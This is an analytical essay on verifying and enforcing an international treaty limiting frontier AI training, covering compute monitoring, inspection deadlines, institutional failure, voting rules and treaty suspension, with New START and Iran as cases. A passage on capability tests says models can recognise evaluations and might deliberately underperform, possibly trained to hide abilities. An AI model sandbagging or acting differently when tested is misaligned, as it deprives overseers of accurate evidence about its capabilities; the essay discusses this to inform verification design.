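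If no method gives enough assurance, the MIRI treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off. This is easy to check because idle equipment draws little or no power, but the owner loses all use of the chips. The treaty also allows inspectors to rely less on physical inspection and more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but a state that wanted to cheat might well do so at one of these sites.

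### Checking a declared training run

A developer training a large model normally saves copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals during the run. Inspectors can pick a checkpoint at random, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. Small differences between chips prevent an exact match. Inspectors may need to repeat only a few dozen stretches to detect faking. If a developer had faked one stretch in twenty, and every repetition of a fake exposed it, 20 random repetitions would catch at least one fake about 64% of the time, and 60 would catch one about 95% of the time.

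The repetition has to happen on a computer that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster that the inspecting side supplies and operates. The inspected state controls the building that houses it and makes sure that only the agreed information, perhaps a pass or fail, leaves the building.

A clever developer might pass this test with a history of training that never happened. Researchers have designed extra tests to catch such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting them as an open problem.

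Cryptography offers another way to check AI development. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay by Dong on the website of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that developers can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, and can use modern cryptography to prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Such proofs usually take much more computation than the work they certify, so for now they look more suitable for records of individual actions than for whole training runs.

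### Searching for undeclared sites

A hidden data centre needs electricity, chips and people, and any of these can reveal it. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites of that size from their buildings, power lines and heat. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A cluster of 1,600 H100s draws only a little over one megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. Inspectors might also have to visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as the very largest data centres, to check that nobody has converted them into data centres.

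Sales records can show where the chips went, except for smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for about 60 clusters of 1,600 chips. Monitoring the factories would prevent new losses but would not find these chips.

The people involved may be the best source of information about a secret frontier project, since it would need skilled researchers, who are in short supply. The same paper estimates that the leading companies employ around 5,000 research staff, and perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. The MIRI treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stop staff from reporting violations, and offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. This helps less when few people know the secret and they are loyal, so a small project with carefully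 chosen staff might never produce a whistleblower.

If the evidence is credible, a state can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a site that one party suspects. The treaty allows up to 20 a year in any one country, and each needs the consent of the whole executive council. The United States and China would also do their own verification using national technical means (a state's own ways of watching others, such as satellites and signals intelligence).

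### What was ready in 2025 and what has changed

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes needed little new technology in 2025, but the more precise methods were much further from ready. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research, but they thought engineers could design and test one of them, a separate secure processor fitted to an existing chip to monitor it, in less than two years.

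The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from July 2025, sounds more hopeful. It found that existing hardware was enough to verify some agreements, and that states could verify rules on development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Like the other July 2025 report, though, it makes success depend on work that governments had not yet paid for on a large scale.

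The hardware was still not ready in late 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the available methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that they vary in maturity and need more research and testing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo) lists network taps, power monitors and proofs that a computer has erased its memory among the supporting technologies that various schemes still need. The political change is clearer, since Chinese and Western researchers wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* together and published it on 24 November 2026, two months after the US and Chinese governments announced their dialogue on AI.

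The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) found that neither government had an institutional structure that combined the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security. An inspector who found something worrying might therefore have to deal with one office that understood the evidence and another that could act on it.

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published proposals that also borrow from nuclear arms control. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI from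 deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, and also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

These proposals concern the military use of AI, and the methods for checking training runs would do little to verify compliance with them. An autonomous cyber weapon may need only a few chips, and satellite images cannot show whether a human approved an attack. A hotline like the proposed one could also be used for suspected training violations, so that a government could ask about a strange building the day it noticed it.

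### How often an alarm means a violation

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. In a hypothetical inspection of 1,000 sites, 5% are breaking the rules. If the check detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant sites, it will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

Of the 50 sites that break the rules, 40 set off an alarm. Of the 950 honest sites, 95 do. The inspectors therefore have 135 alarms, and the share that point to a real violation is

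40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%.

About seven in ten alarms are false, even though the check correctly clears 90% of honest sites. The inspectors also miss ten violations. If 1% of sites were breaking the rules, fewer than 8% of alarms would be correct, so alarms would become less reliable as states became more honest.

Requiring a second check with the same accuracy to agree would make alarms much more reliable. Both checks would raise an alarm at 32 of the 50 guilty sites and at nine or ten of the 950 honest ones, so about 77% of double alarms would be real violations. But inspectors who wait for both alarms would catch 64% of violations instead of 80%. The calculation also assumes that the two checks err independently. A second power meter would add almost nothing if it misread the same unusual but legal job as the first, whereas a power meter and a whistleblower are much less likely to be wrong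 for the same reason. This is the main argument for using several of the six layers at once.

A single alarm justifies asking questions but is weak grounds for sanctions. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe responses to ambiguous evidence: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks in a narrow area, a temporary pause of the chips, and finally partial penalties. Each step improves the evidence or limits the damage, but also takes time.

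### How a short training run can beat the inspectors

The MIRI treaty's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this part of the treaty draws, allows up to ten days for an explanation. Once the executive council calls for a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours.

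A training run can be just as fast. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, so 1,600 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time. This assumes that the chips use low-precision numbers and run at half their peak speed, which they call optimistic. At a more cautious 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, the run would take about 18 days.

Even if a rival spotted the building by satellite on the first day of the run, the five days for clarification and 24 hours for access would take six days, not counting the council's debate. At the faster speed, the violator would then have little more than a day of training left. In practice, the rival would probably take longer than a day to spot the building, and the inspectors would arrive after the run had ended.

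The draft's article on inspections lets a state request an inspection directly, apparently without waiting for clarification first. That would cut the fixed delay to 24 hours, plus however long the council took to agree. This might be quick enough to interrupt a run on 1,600 chips, but a run on 10,000 chips would finish in little more than a day.

Inspectors who come too late could still find the chips and perhaps some records, but by then the owner could have copied the model file elsewhere. Officials may search people and vehicles that leave the site during the 24 hours before an inspection. Even so, someone could send the file over a network or could have removed it the day before the searches began.

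The six-day delay matters much less for a run at today's frontier. The same 1,600 chips would need about 20 years to perform 10^27 operations, and even 100,000 H100s would need several months. The problem comes mainly from the treaty's low limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin of safety, because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, but this also gives a violator a much shorter run to hide. The treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on continuous monitoring of declared chips and tight control of new ones. Challenge inspections could deter a state from building a hidden cluster, but they might not stop a short run in time.

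### Why capabilities are harder to check than chips

Governments worry about what an AI model can do, and the number of chips behind it is only a rough guide to that. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it exists.

The guide becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two to give the same assurance. Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate the draft cites, the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

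This is why the MIRI treaty restricts research on algorithms as well as training. Research is much harder to police, since a few people with ordinary computers can come up with a good idea. Some improvements don't need new training. For example, a better way of prompting an old model can make it perform much better on an important task, and inspectors who only check training runs wouldn't detect the change.

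Tests on finished models could fill part of the gap. Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: making sure that the inspectors have the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and designing tests that work. Engineers have made some progress with the first two. Secure areas inside a chip can test a model without revealing the model to the inspectors or the test questions to the model's owner. They can also confirm that the tested model's weights match those of the model in use. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. However, a determined government may still be able to break the security of existing chips.

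Designing the tests is a harder problem. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because the inspectors may have asked the wrong question or used a poor method. A count of chips can also be wrong, but inspectors can repeat it, and they know roughly what any uncounted chips could do.

Models can also identify a situation as a likely test, and some state this in their output while working through it. This may not change their behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how they would act in ordinary use. Tests of ability are also less reliable for this reason, because a model that recognises one could deliberately do badly. A government that wanted to hide a capability could even train its model to do this.

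MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods still calls evaluating frontier models a difficult problem, and suggests that evaluations might catch up if an international agreement slowed progress. Governments would then have to start with limits on chips and computation, and rely on capability tests only later. Under the MIRI treaty, which takes this approach, a technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to decide whether to change the limits. If a model deliberately did badly on these tests, the body could conclude that a limit was safe when it was already too high.

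## Deciding that an institution has failed

A body that misjudges one model has made a mistake, but governments may still want to keep it. It is harder to tell when the institution itself has failed, partly because people use "failed" to describe several different problems. Some of these problems warrant suspension, while others warrant a review of how the body works or a new body. The wrong remedy can do more harm than the failure. For example, if the parties suspended their limits on training because their council was deadlocked, they would lose the limits without resolving the deadlock.

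### Six kinds of failure and their remedies

When a member cheats, the usual remedy is to suspend some of its rights or some of the other parties' obligations to it. The institution itself may have worked well, since the cheating was detected. Some cases, however, call for a review of the inspections as well as action against the member. Syria, for example, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which the OPCW appeared to have eliminated by 2016. But according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, later OPCW investigations proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

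Suspension is a suitable response when inspectors lose access to a site, but it has to come quickly. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's surveillance cameras from its nuclear sites, and inspectors could not later recover what the cameras would have recorded. A two-week gap in monitoring a data centre could be long enough for a prohibited training run. The sensible first step is to halt work at the affected site and leave the rest of the agreement in force.

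A deadlocked council needs a review of its voting rules, because suspending it would change very little. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, still meets every year but last negotiated a treaty, on nuclear tests, in 1996.

Capture means that one state or industry controls a body that is supposed to restrain it. In the early 1960s many members of the International Whaling Commission had their own whaling fleets, and the commission kept Antarctic quotas above the level its scientific advisers recommended. A review helps only if the state or industry in control does not run it. Otherwise the remaining members will probably have to build a replacement. An AI body would be vulnerable to industry capture because many of the people able to evaluate frontier models work for the few companies that make them.

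Obsolete rules need quick review, because a training limit that has become too loose gives less protection every month. Under the MIRI treaty, the director-general can change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, so either the United States or China could restore the obsolete limit by refusing to approve the change. If one state blocks every amendment, the others may have to write a new agreement without that state.

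Leaked secrets can justify replacing an institution, but inspections may lapse for years in the meantime. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership. That December the Security Council replaced the inspectorate with a new one, whose inspectors were employed by the UN instead of being on loan from governments. Iraq did not admit them until November 2002, almost four years after the old inspectors had left. After a smaller leak, members could keep the limits in force but stop sending data while they investigate.

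The MIRI treaty makes it hard to say what would count as a leak. Its technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, unfiltered. Details of a French company's training run could therefore reach American and Chinese intelligence services without anyone breaking the rules.

A body may produce very little because its members do not want it to act, or because its staff lack the skills or money. These failures can look alike from outside, and the political scientist Julia Gray advises governments to find out which one they face before they reform anything. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026) argues that redesigning an institution cannot supply political will, and that extra resources cannot end a dispute between members.

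### How often organisations die or stop working

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) gives the broadest count of defunct organisations. It covers 561 bodies founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) were defunct. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had lasted less than 20. The average is not the life expectancy of a new organisation, because it leaves out the organisations that still exist.

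The study counts an organisation as dead even if a successor has replaced it, which considerably raises the number of deaths. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or were absorbed into other bodies. Member states dissolved 58, four reached the end of a fixed term, and 48 were counted as dead after more than ten years without activity. Dissolution, expiry and inactivity together account for only about 20% of the 561 organisations, which helps to explain why Gray's 2026 brief states that international organisations very rarely die outright.

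The risk varies with the kind of work. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compares organisations with a statistical model that takes account of region, membership and scope. When the model treats a replaced or merged organisation as still alive, its coefficient for security bodies, a group that includes disarmament organisations, is 0.581. The risk of death relative to economic organisations is therefore

e^0.581 ≈ 1.8.

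The coefficient for technical and scientific bodies is −0.754, a relative risk of about 0.47. The difference for security bodies is no longer statistically significant if replacement counts as death.

A standards body like the one Trager proposes would resemble the technical organisations, which are less likely to end, whereas a verification body would resemble the security organisations. Security organisations tend to end during geopolitical upheaval, and states tend not to replace them. *What Kills International Organizations?* (2021), a later article by the same researcher, also identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. An AI verification body would thus be most likely to collapse in a crisis between the United States and China, when each would most need to know what the other was training. The data exclude organisations with only two members, so they are weaker evidence about a body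 made up of just those two countries.

Large organisations seem less likely to die. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones.

Many organisations that survive do little of what their founders intended. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) rated 70 economic organisations year by year between 1948 and 2013. About 52% were alive, 10% were dead and 38% were what she calls zombies, which maintain some activity but make no progress towards their goals.

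Gray counts an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations omits it or lists it as inactive. To count as alive, it must hold at least one meeting a year, and its members must trade with one another at least as much as their wealth, distance, language and similar factors would predict. Gray calls an organisation a zombie if it is active but its members trade less than predicted.

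The 38% is a rough figure, because some groups of neighbours will always trade less than a model predicts, however good their organisation is. It also leaves out success in new fields. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade but went on to build what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. For an AI body, the equivalent measure might be the share of large data centres that inspectors have recently checked.

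A dormant organisation can still be worth keeping. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation was set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid and had lost its main purpose by the late 1950s. Its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which still exists. Gray argues that a dormant body can preserve legal authority and institutional memory at low cost. This may be true of an AI forum or standards body, but limits on AI training depend on continuous checks, so an inspectorate that goes dormant for a year has failed even if it later revives.

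### How to write a trigger

A trigger is the event or finding that sets off suspension, review or a fallback. It can be measurable or based on judgement. A measurable trigger might read: "If a party refuses inspectors entry to a declared data centre for more than 72 hours, it must switch off the chips there until it admits the inspectors." A trigger based on judgement might allow suspension when "the agreement no longer serves its purpose".

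The measurable version is quick, and a government can know in advance what will happen if it refuses entry. But it misses a state that moves its chips elsewhere and then admits inspectors on time. A state could also refuse entry for 71 hours, admit inspectors for an afternoon and then refuse again, though counting the hours over a whole year would prevent this. A rival could abuse the clause too, by asking to enter a sensitive site when the host was certain to refuse.

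The United Nations has long had a measurable trigger for suspending voting rights. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years, though the Assembly may excuse a state that cannot pay. In the late 1990s the United States paid just enough to keep its vote. When the Soviet Union reached the limit in 1964 over peacekeeping costs, most members were unwilling to apply the rule to a great power, even though the threshold was clear, so the Assembly went through almost a whole session without formal votes.

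The MIRI treaty sets several measurable limits, such as the 24 hours a state has to open a suspected site. But its articles on inspections and disputes do not automatically penalize a state that refuses. The executive council must first find that a violation occurred, which requires both the United States and China to agree.

A judgement that an institution has failed can cover events that no drafter foresaw, such as a training method that needs very few chips, but reasonable people will disagree about it. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six arrangements for governing AI as "strong", "adequate", "strained" or "failing" on qualities such as accountability and resilience. Rost made all the ratings alone and accepts that another analyst could differ, especially on the line between adequate and strained. If the right to suspend a treaty depended on that line,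 a government that wanted to leave and its opponents would each find an analyst who supported their position.

Each of the six failures has some measurable sign, though none of the signs is complete. The figures in this table are only illustrations:

| Failure | Measurable sign | What the sign misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A member cheats** | Two independent checks point to an undeclared training run | A run that nobody detects |
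| **Inspectors lose access** | Refusals add up to 72 hours in a year | A site that the owner emptied beforehand |
| **The council is deadlocked** | A complaint waits 30 days without a decision | A council that decides only trivial matters |
| **One state or industry captures the body** | A quarter of senior staff come from one country or company | Pressure on staff from elsewhere |
| **The rules are obsolete** | A model trained within the limits shows a banned ability | An ability that nobody tested for |
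| **The body leaks secrets** | Confidential data turn up outside it | Copying that nobody discovers |

The first sign requires two checks because, when violations are rare, most single alarms can be false. Members can also game the signs. A deadlocked council could restart the 30-day clock by "deciding" to ask for another report, and an inspectorate could improve its figures by revisiting sites it already knows are clean.

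Negotiators can combine the two kinds of trigger. A measurable event would force the council to meet and judge, by a set deadline, how serious the event was. The treaty would also have to state what happens if the council misses the deadline. Without that default, a state could defeat even a precise trigger by keeping the council divided.

### Consensus and reverse consensus

Somebody has to confirm that the event took place. The secretariat can do this for simple facts, such as how long a guard kept inspectors at the gate. It is a poor judge of whether the institution still has a purpose, because its staff would lose their jobs if they decided it had none. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes a school of research which holds that officials who have finished their task look for new ones to justify their organisation's existence. But a weak secretariat is not the solution. In Gray's data on economic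 organisations, those whose secretariats had real power over policy were more likely to be alive, although this does not prove that the power kept them alive.

Member states make the larger decisions, and their voting rule strongly affects whether a measure passes. Under consensus, any one member can block a measure, while under reverse consensus it goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

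The MIRI treaty requires the council's consensus for a challenge inspection, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, so it could delay an inspection by rejecting them.

A related draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, has no such veto. A majority of its 15-member council, which would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, could approve a challenge inspection.

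Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to settle doubts by consultation first but preserves their right to request a challenge inspection without doing so. The executive council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention, and only if three-quarters of all its members vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected can take part in the decision.

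| Treaty | Council members | What it takes to stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| **MIRI** | 2 at first | 1 objection |
| **If Anyone Builds It** | 15 | 8 votes against, if all members vote |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 41 | 31 votes against |

If both the accuser and the accused sit on the OPCW's council, 39 members can vote, and it still takes 31 votes to stop the inspection. The inspection therefore goes ahead if at least nine members don't vote to stop it. Western states hold ten of the seats, so Russia or China would be very unlikely to stop an inspection that the Western group supported.

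No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so the three-quarters vote remains untested. The OPCW still prepares for one, and a review conference has asked the secretariat to improve its readiness (OPCW, 2025). Governments may fear accusing another state and finding nothing, or inviting a request against themselves. They have also used milder procedures, such as the fact-finding missions in Syria. As the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington points out, the convention does not let the OPCW demand access to a suspect site unless a member state asks (FDD, 2021). Reverse consensus makes an inspection hard to block, but a government must still be willing to request one.

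The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used reverse consensus far more often. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. Now a ruling stands unless every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But the WTO still appoints its appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments until the appeals body could no longer hear cases, in December 2019. The MIRI treaty has the same weakness, because its council needs consensus to appoint the director-general and adopt the budget. Even if inspections no longer required consensus, either country could stop the work by blocking the appointment or the budget.

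In a council of two, the chemical weapons rule would let every request succeed. If the United States accused China, both would have to stand aside and nobody would be left to vote. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would then be the main protection against harassment. But a friendly state could exploit the limit by using up the 20 with requests to inspect harmless sites.

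### The case for a veto

The best argument for a veto is that the most important states might not join without one. The great powers insisted on it when they founded the United Nations in 1945, and American delegates warned smaller countries that there would be no charter otherwise. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had lost a great power over an important vote. In 1933 its assembly condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1, and Japan left. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join an AI agreement only if it suits their security and economic interests. They also want few countries to have a say over changes, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

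If China or the United States left a verification body, about half of frontier AI development would go unmonitored, though the body might well survive. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* found that organisations are more likely to die when a larger share of their members leaves, but that they tend to survive the departure of a region's dominant power, which often returns after reforms. The body's survival would do little to limit frontier development if one of the two leading developers were training without restriction in the meantime.

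Great powers have nevertheless accepted inspections that they could not veto in a council. All five permanent members of the Security Council belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year without a vote. Russia has also stayed in the OPCW, which implements the chemical weapons convention, after losing major votes there. Eighty-two states voted in 2018 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Orakhelashvili (2020) reports that Russia called the decision illegitimate, partly because 111 of the 193 members had not supported it. In 2023 Russia lost its seat on the executive council for the first time, according to FDD (2024).

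These examples are weaker than they look. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, so the United States can still block such inspections even though it gave up a veto in the council. Chemical weapons also mattered much less to the great powers in the 1990s than frontier AI does now. A government that expects AI to determine its economic and military future will be more reluctant to let foreign inspectors in.

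Scher and colleagues limit the effect of a veto by having the United States and China also run their own verification. If China blocked an inspection, American satellites and informants could keep watching the site, though they might not be able to tell what its chips were computing. The draft also lets a party with credible evidence of a serious violation take "protective actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are supposed to be a last resort, but the council reviews them only afterwards. A veto could therefore block an inspection that might settle a suspicion peacefully, while still allowing a much more dangerous response such as a military strike.

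One compromise would be to use reverse consensus for inspections and keep consensus for penalties. A great power would have to let inspectors establish the facts but could still block sanctions against itself. Another would let a country veto an inspection, but its accuser could then suspend some of its own obligations without a further vote. Snapback, the automatic return of lifted sanctions, works similarly. Such a clause would have to limit which sites a state could ask to inspect. Otherwise a government that wanted to resume training could demand access to its rival's most secret military laboratory, expecting a refusal that would allow it to suspend its obligations.

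## Suspending obligations, members or the work itself

If a treaty provides only for "suspension", it is unclear what stops. A government may stop carrying out its duties, as Russia did under the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. An organisation may take away a member's rights, usually its vote, while still holding it to its duties. The members may stop the organisation's work, including its meetings and inspections. Or an official may halt an AI activity, such as a single training run, without suspending the treaty, its members or its organisation.

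Suspending obligations and suspending work can have opposite effects on safety. If China suspended its duties under a treaty limiting frontier AI development, Chinese companies could train larger models the next day, whereas an inspector who halted a Chinese training run would reduce the amount of training. Stopping dangerous work quickly therefore requires a different clause from letting governments respond to cheating.

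### What treaty law allows

Article 57 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows the parties to suspend a treaty for all of them or for one, either under its suspension clause or, at any time, by unanimous agreement.

Article 58 lets some parties to a treaty suspend provisions among themselves if the treaty permits it. If the treaty neither permits nor forbids this, they must notify the other parties, and the suspension must respect those parties' rights and be compatible with the treaty's purpose. The United States and China could hardly use this article to suspend a training limit between themselves, because that limit would be the main reason the other parties joined.

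Article 59 could help governments replace a weak institution. When all the parties to a treaty conclude a later one on the same subject, the later treaty normally ends the earlier one, but the parties can choose to suspend it instead. Governments could suspend the old treaty while they try out a new AI inspectorate, and provide for the treaty to resume if the inspectorate fails.

The rules on breach in Article 60 are simpler for bilateral treaties than for multilateral ones. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, which can include unlawfully repudiating the treaty, the other may suspend all or part of it. But if a treaty gives its parties a general right to suspend, Article 44 lets them use that right only for the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise. A government that wanted to suspend inspections because inspection data had leaked might then have to suspend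 the training limits too. Drafters can avoid this by listing which parts a party may suspend separately.

A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify suspension under Article 62. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks a likely case would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members. The argument might fail, though, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. The MIRI draft treaty includes extensive provisions for outsiders that try to build superintelligence, so its parties could hardly claim that they did not foresee one.

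A government that relies on one of these grounds must follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify the other parties in writing, give its reasons and wait at least three months before acting, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement, and if they haven't reached one after 12 months, either side can start conciliation through the UN Secretary-General. In three months, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed could complete about 30 training runs at the MIRI treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so an AI treaty would need its own timetable, which the convention allows. Under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and behaves as if it accepts the situation can lose the right to suspend.

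Suspension temporarily releases the parties from their duties but leaves the rest of their legal relationship in place. Article 72 also forbids them to obstruct the treaty's resumption. For an AI agreement, this would presumably rule out destroying chip registers or removing monitoring equipment. It is much less clear whether a state could train a model far above the suspended limit. The limit would not apply, but restoring it might be pointless once the model existed.

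### Russia and New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each side inspected the other's bases until March 2020, when the two governments stopped the inspections because of Covid-19. The inspections never resumed, and in August 2022 Russia announced that it would not admit American inspectors for the time being.

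President Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the whole New START treaty. Parliament approved the suspension the next day, and he signed the law on 28 February. The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, so Russia relied on general treaty law and accused the United States of a material breach. One complaint, repeated in the state outlet Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), was that the United States had improperly excluded 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers from its count by declaring them converted. The American government rejected the suspension as legally invalid. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, so the convention's three-month procedure for suspending a treaty applied between the two countries only as far as it reflects customary law. No court ruled on the dispute.

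When Russia suspended New START, it promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits but stopped nearly everything that let the United States check them. The United States responded with similar measures while staying within the limits. It withheld its regular data on warheads and launchers in March 2023, and in June it stopped most notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. By January 2025, the State Department could no longer certify that Russia was within the warhead limit, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024.

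That much doubt was tolerable for nuclear weapons, because a few extra warheads hardly change the balance between countries that have thousands. It would be more serious for AI, where one undetected training run could produce a model that a rival cannot match. If a suspension stops the inspections first and leaves the limits formally in place, the parties lose the inspections, which are the more useful part of the agreement.

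The terms for resuming were also hard to meet. Putin wanted the British and French arsenals taken into account, but neither country belonged to the treaty. Meanwhile, the treaty's term kept running, and both sides had already used its only permitted five-year extension in February 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty ended, but President Trump said, "If it expires, it expires" (Kyiv Independent, *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions*, 2026). Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and wanted one that included China, which refuses to join until the United States and Russia make deep cuts.

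New START expired on 5 February 2026, after almost three years of suspension. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a future deal. When the six months ended, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in making further proposals. An AI treaty could specify that time spent suspended does not count towards its expiry. This would keep the treaty from expiring during a suspension, but it would not make the parties want to return to it.

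### Iran and the nuclear inspectors

Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in 2025, after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. The agency's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, the day before Israel's attack, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Iran's parliament voted for suspension on 25 June, with no votes against, and the president put the law into effect on 2 July. From then on, every inspection needed approval from Iran's Supreme National Security Council. The agency's remaining inspectors left the country on 4 July.

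Iran had not withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to accept inspections. Its agreement with the IAEA had no clause for suspending inspections, and the agency's position was that the agreement remained fully in force. This made little practical difference while inspectors could not get in. Before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Afterwards, the agency could not verify where the material was.

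Inspectors slowly regained some access. They watched the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor in late August, and on 9 September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections might resume. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites that autumn but not the bombed enrichment plants. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, after UN sanctions returned and the agency's board passed a new resolution.

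The case is awkward for AI agreements that allow force as a last resort, as the MIRI draft does. An attack may destroy chips, but it also gives the attacked government a reason to expel inspectors just when other countries most need to know which chips survived. Model weights would be harder to track than uranium, which stays in a physical container. A government could copy the weights to another site before the attack, and inspectors who returned months later would have little hope of tracing every copy.

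### How the Iran snapback worked

The sanctions that returned in September 2025 did so through an unusual voting rule. Under a nuclear deal of 2015, Iran had accepted limits on its programme and the UN Security Council had lifted sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, without risking a Russian or Chinese veto. Security Council resolution 2231 gave them a procedure with these steps:

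1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the council that it believes Iran is significantly failing to keep its commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. A council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody has done so within ten days, the council's president must propose one.
3. The council votes on that resolution before the 30 days are over.
4. If it does not pass, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day.

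The sanctions would return unless the council adopted a resolution to keep the relief, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. Russia and China wanted to keep the relief, but their vetoes were useless because a veto can only prevent the council from adopting something. They had agreed to this arrangement in 2015.

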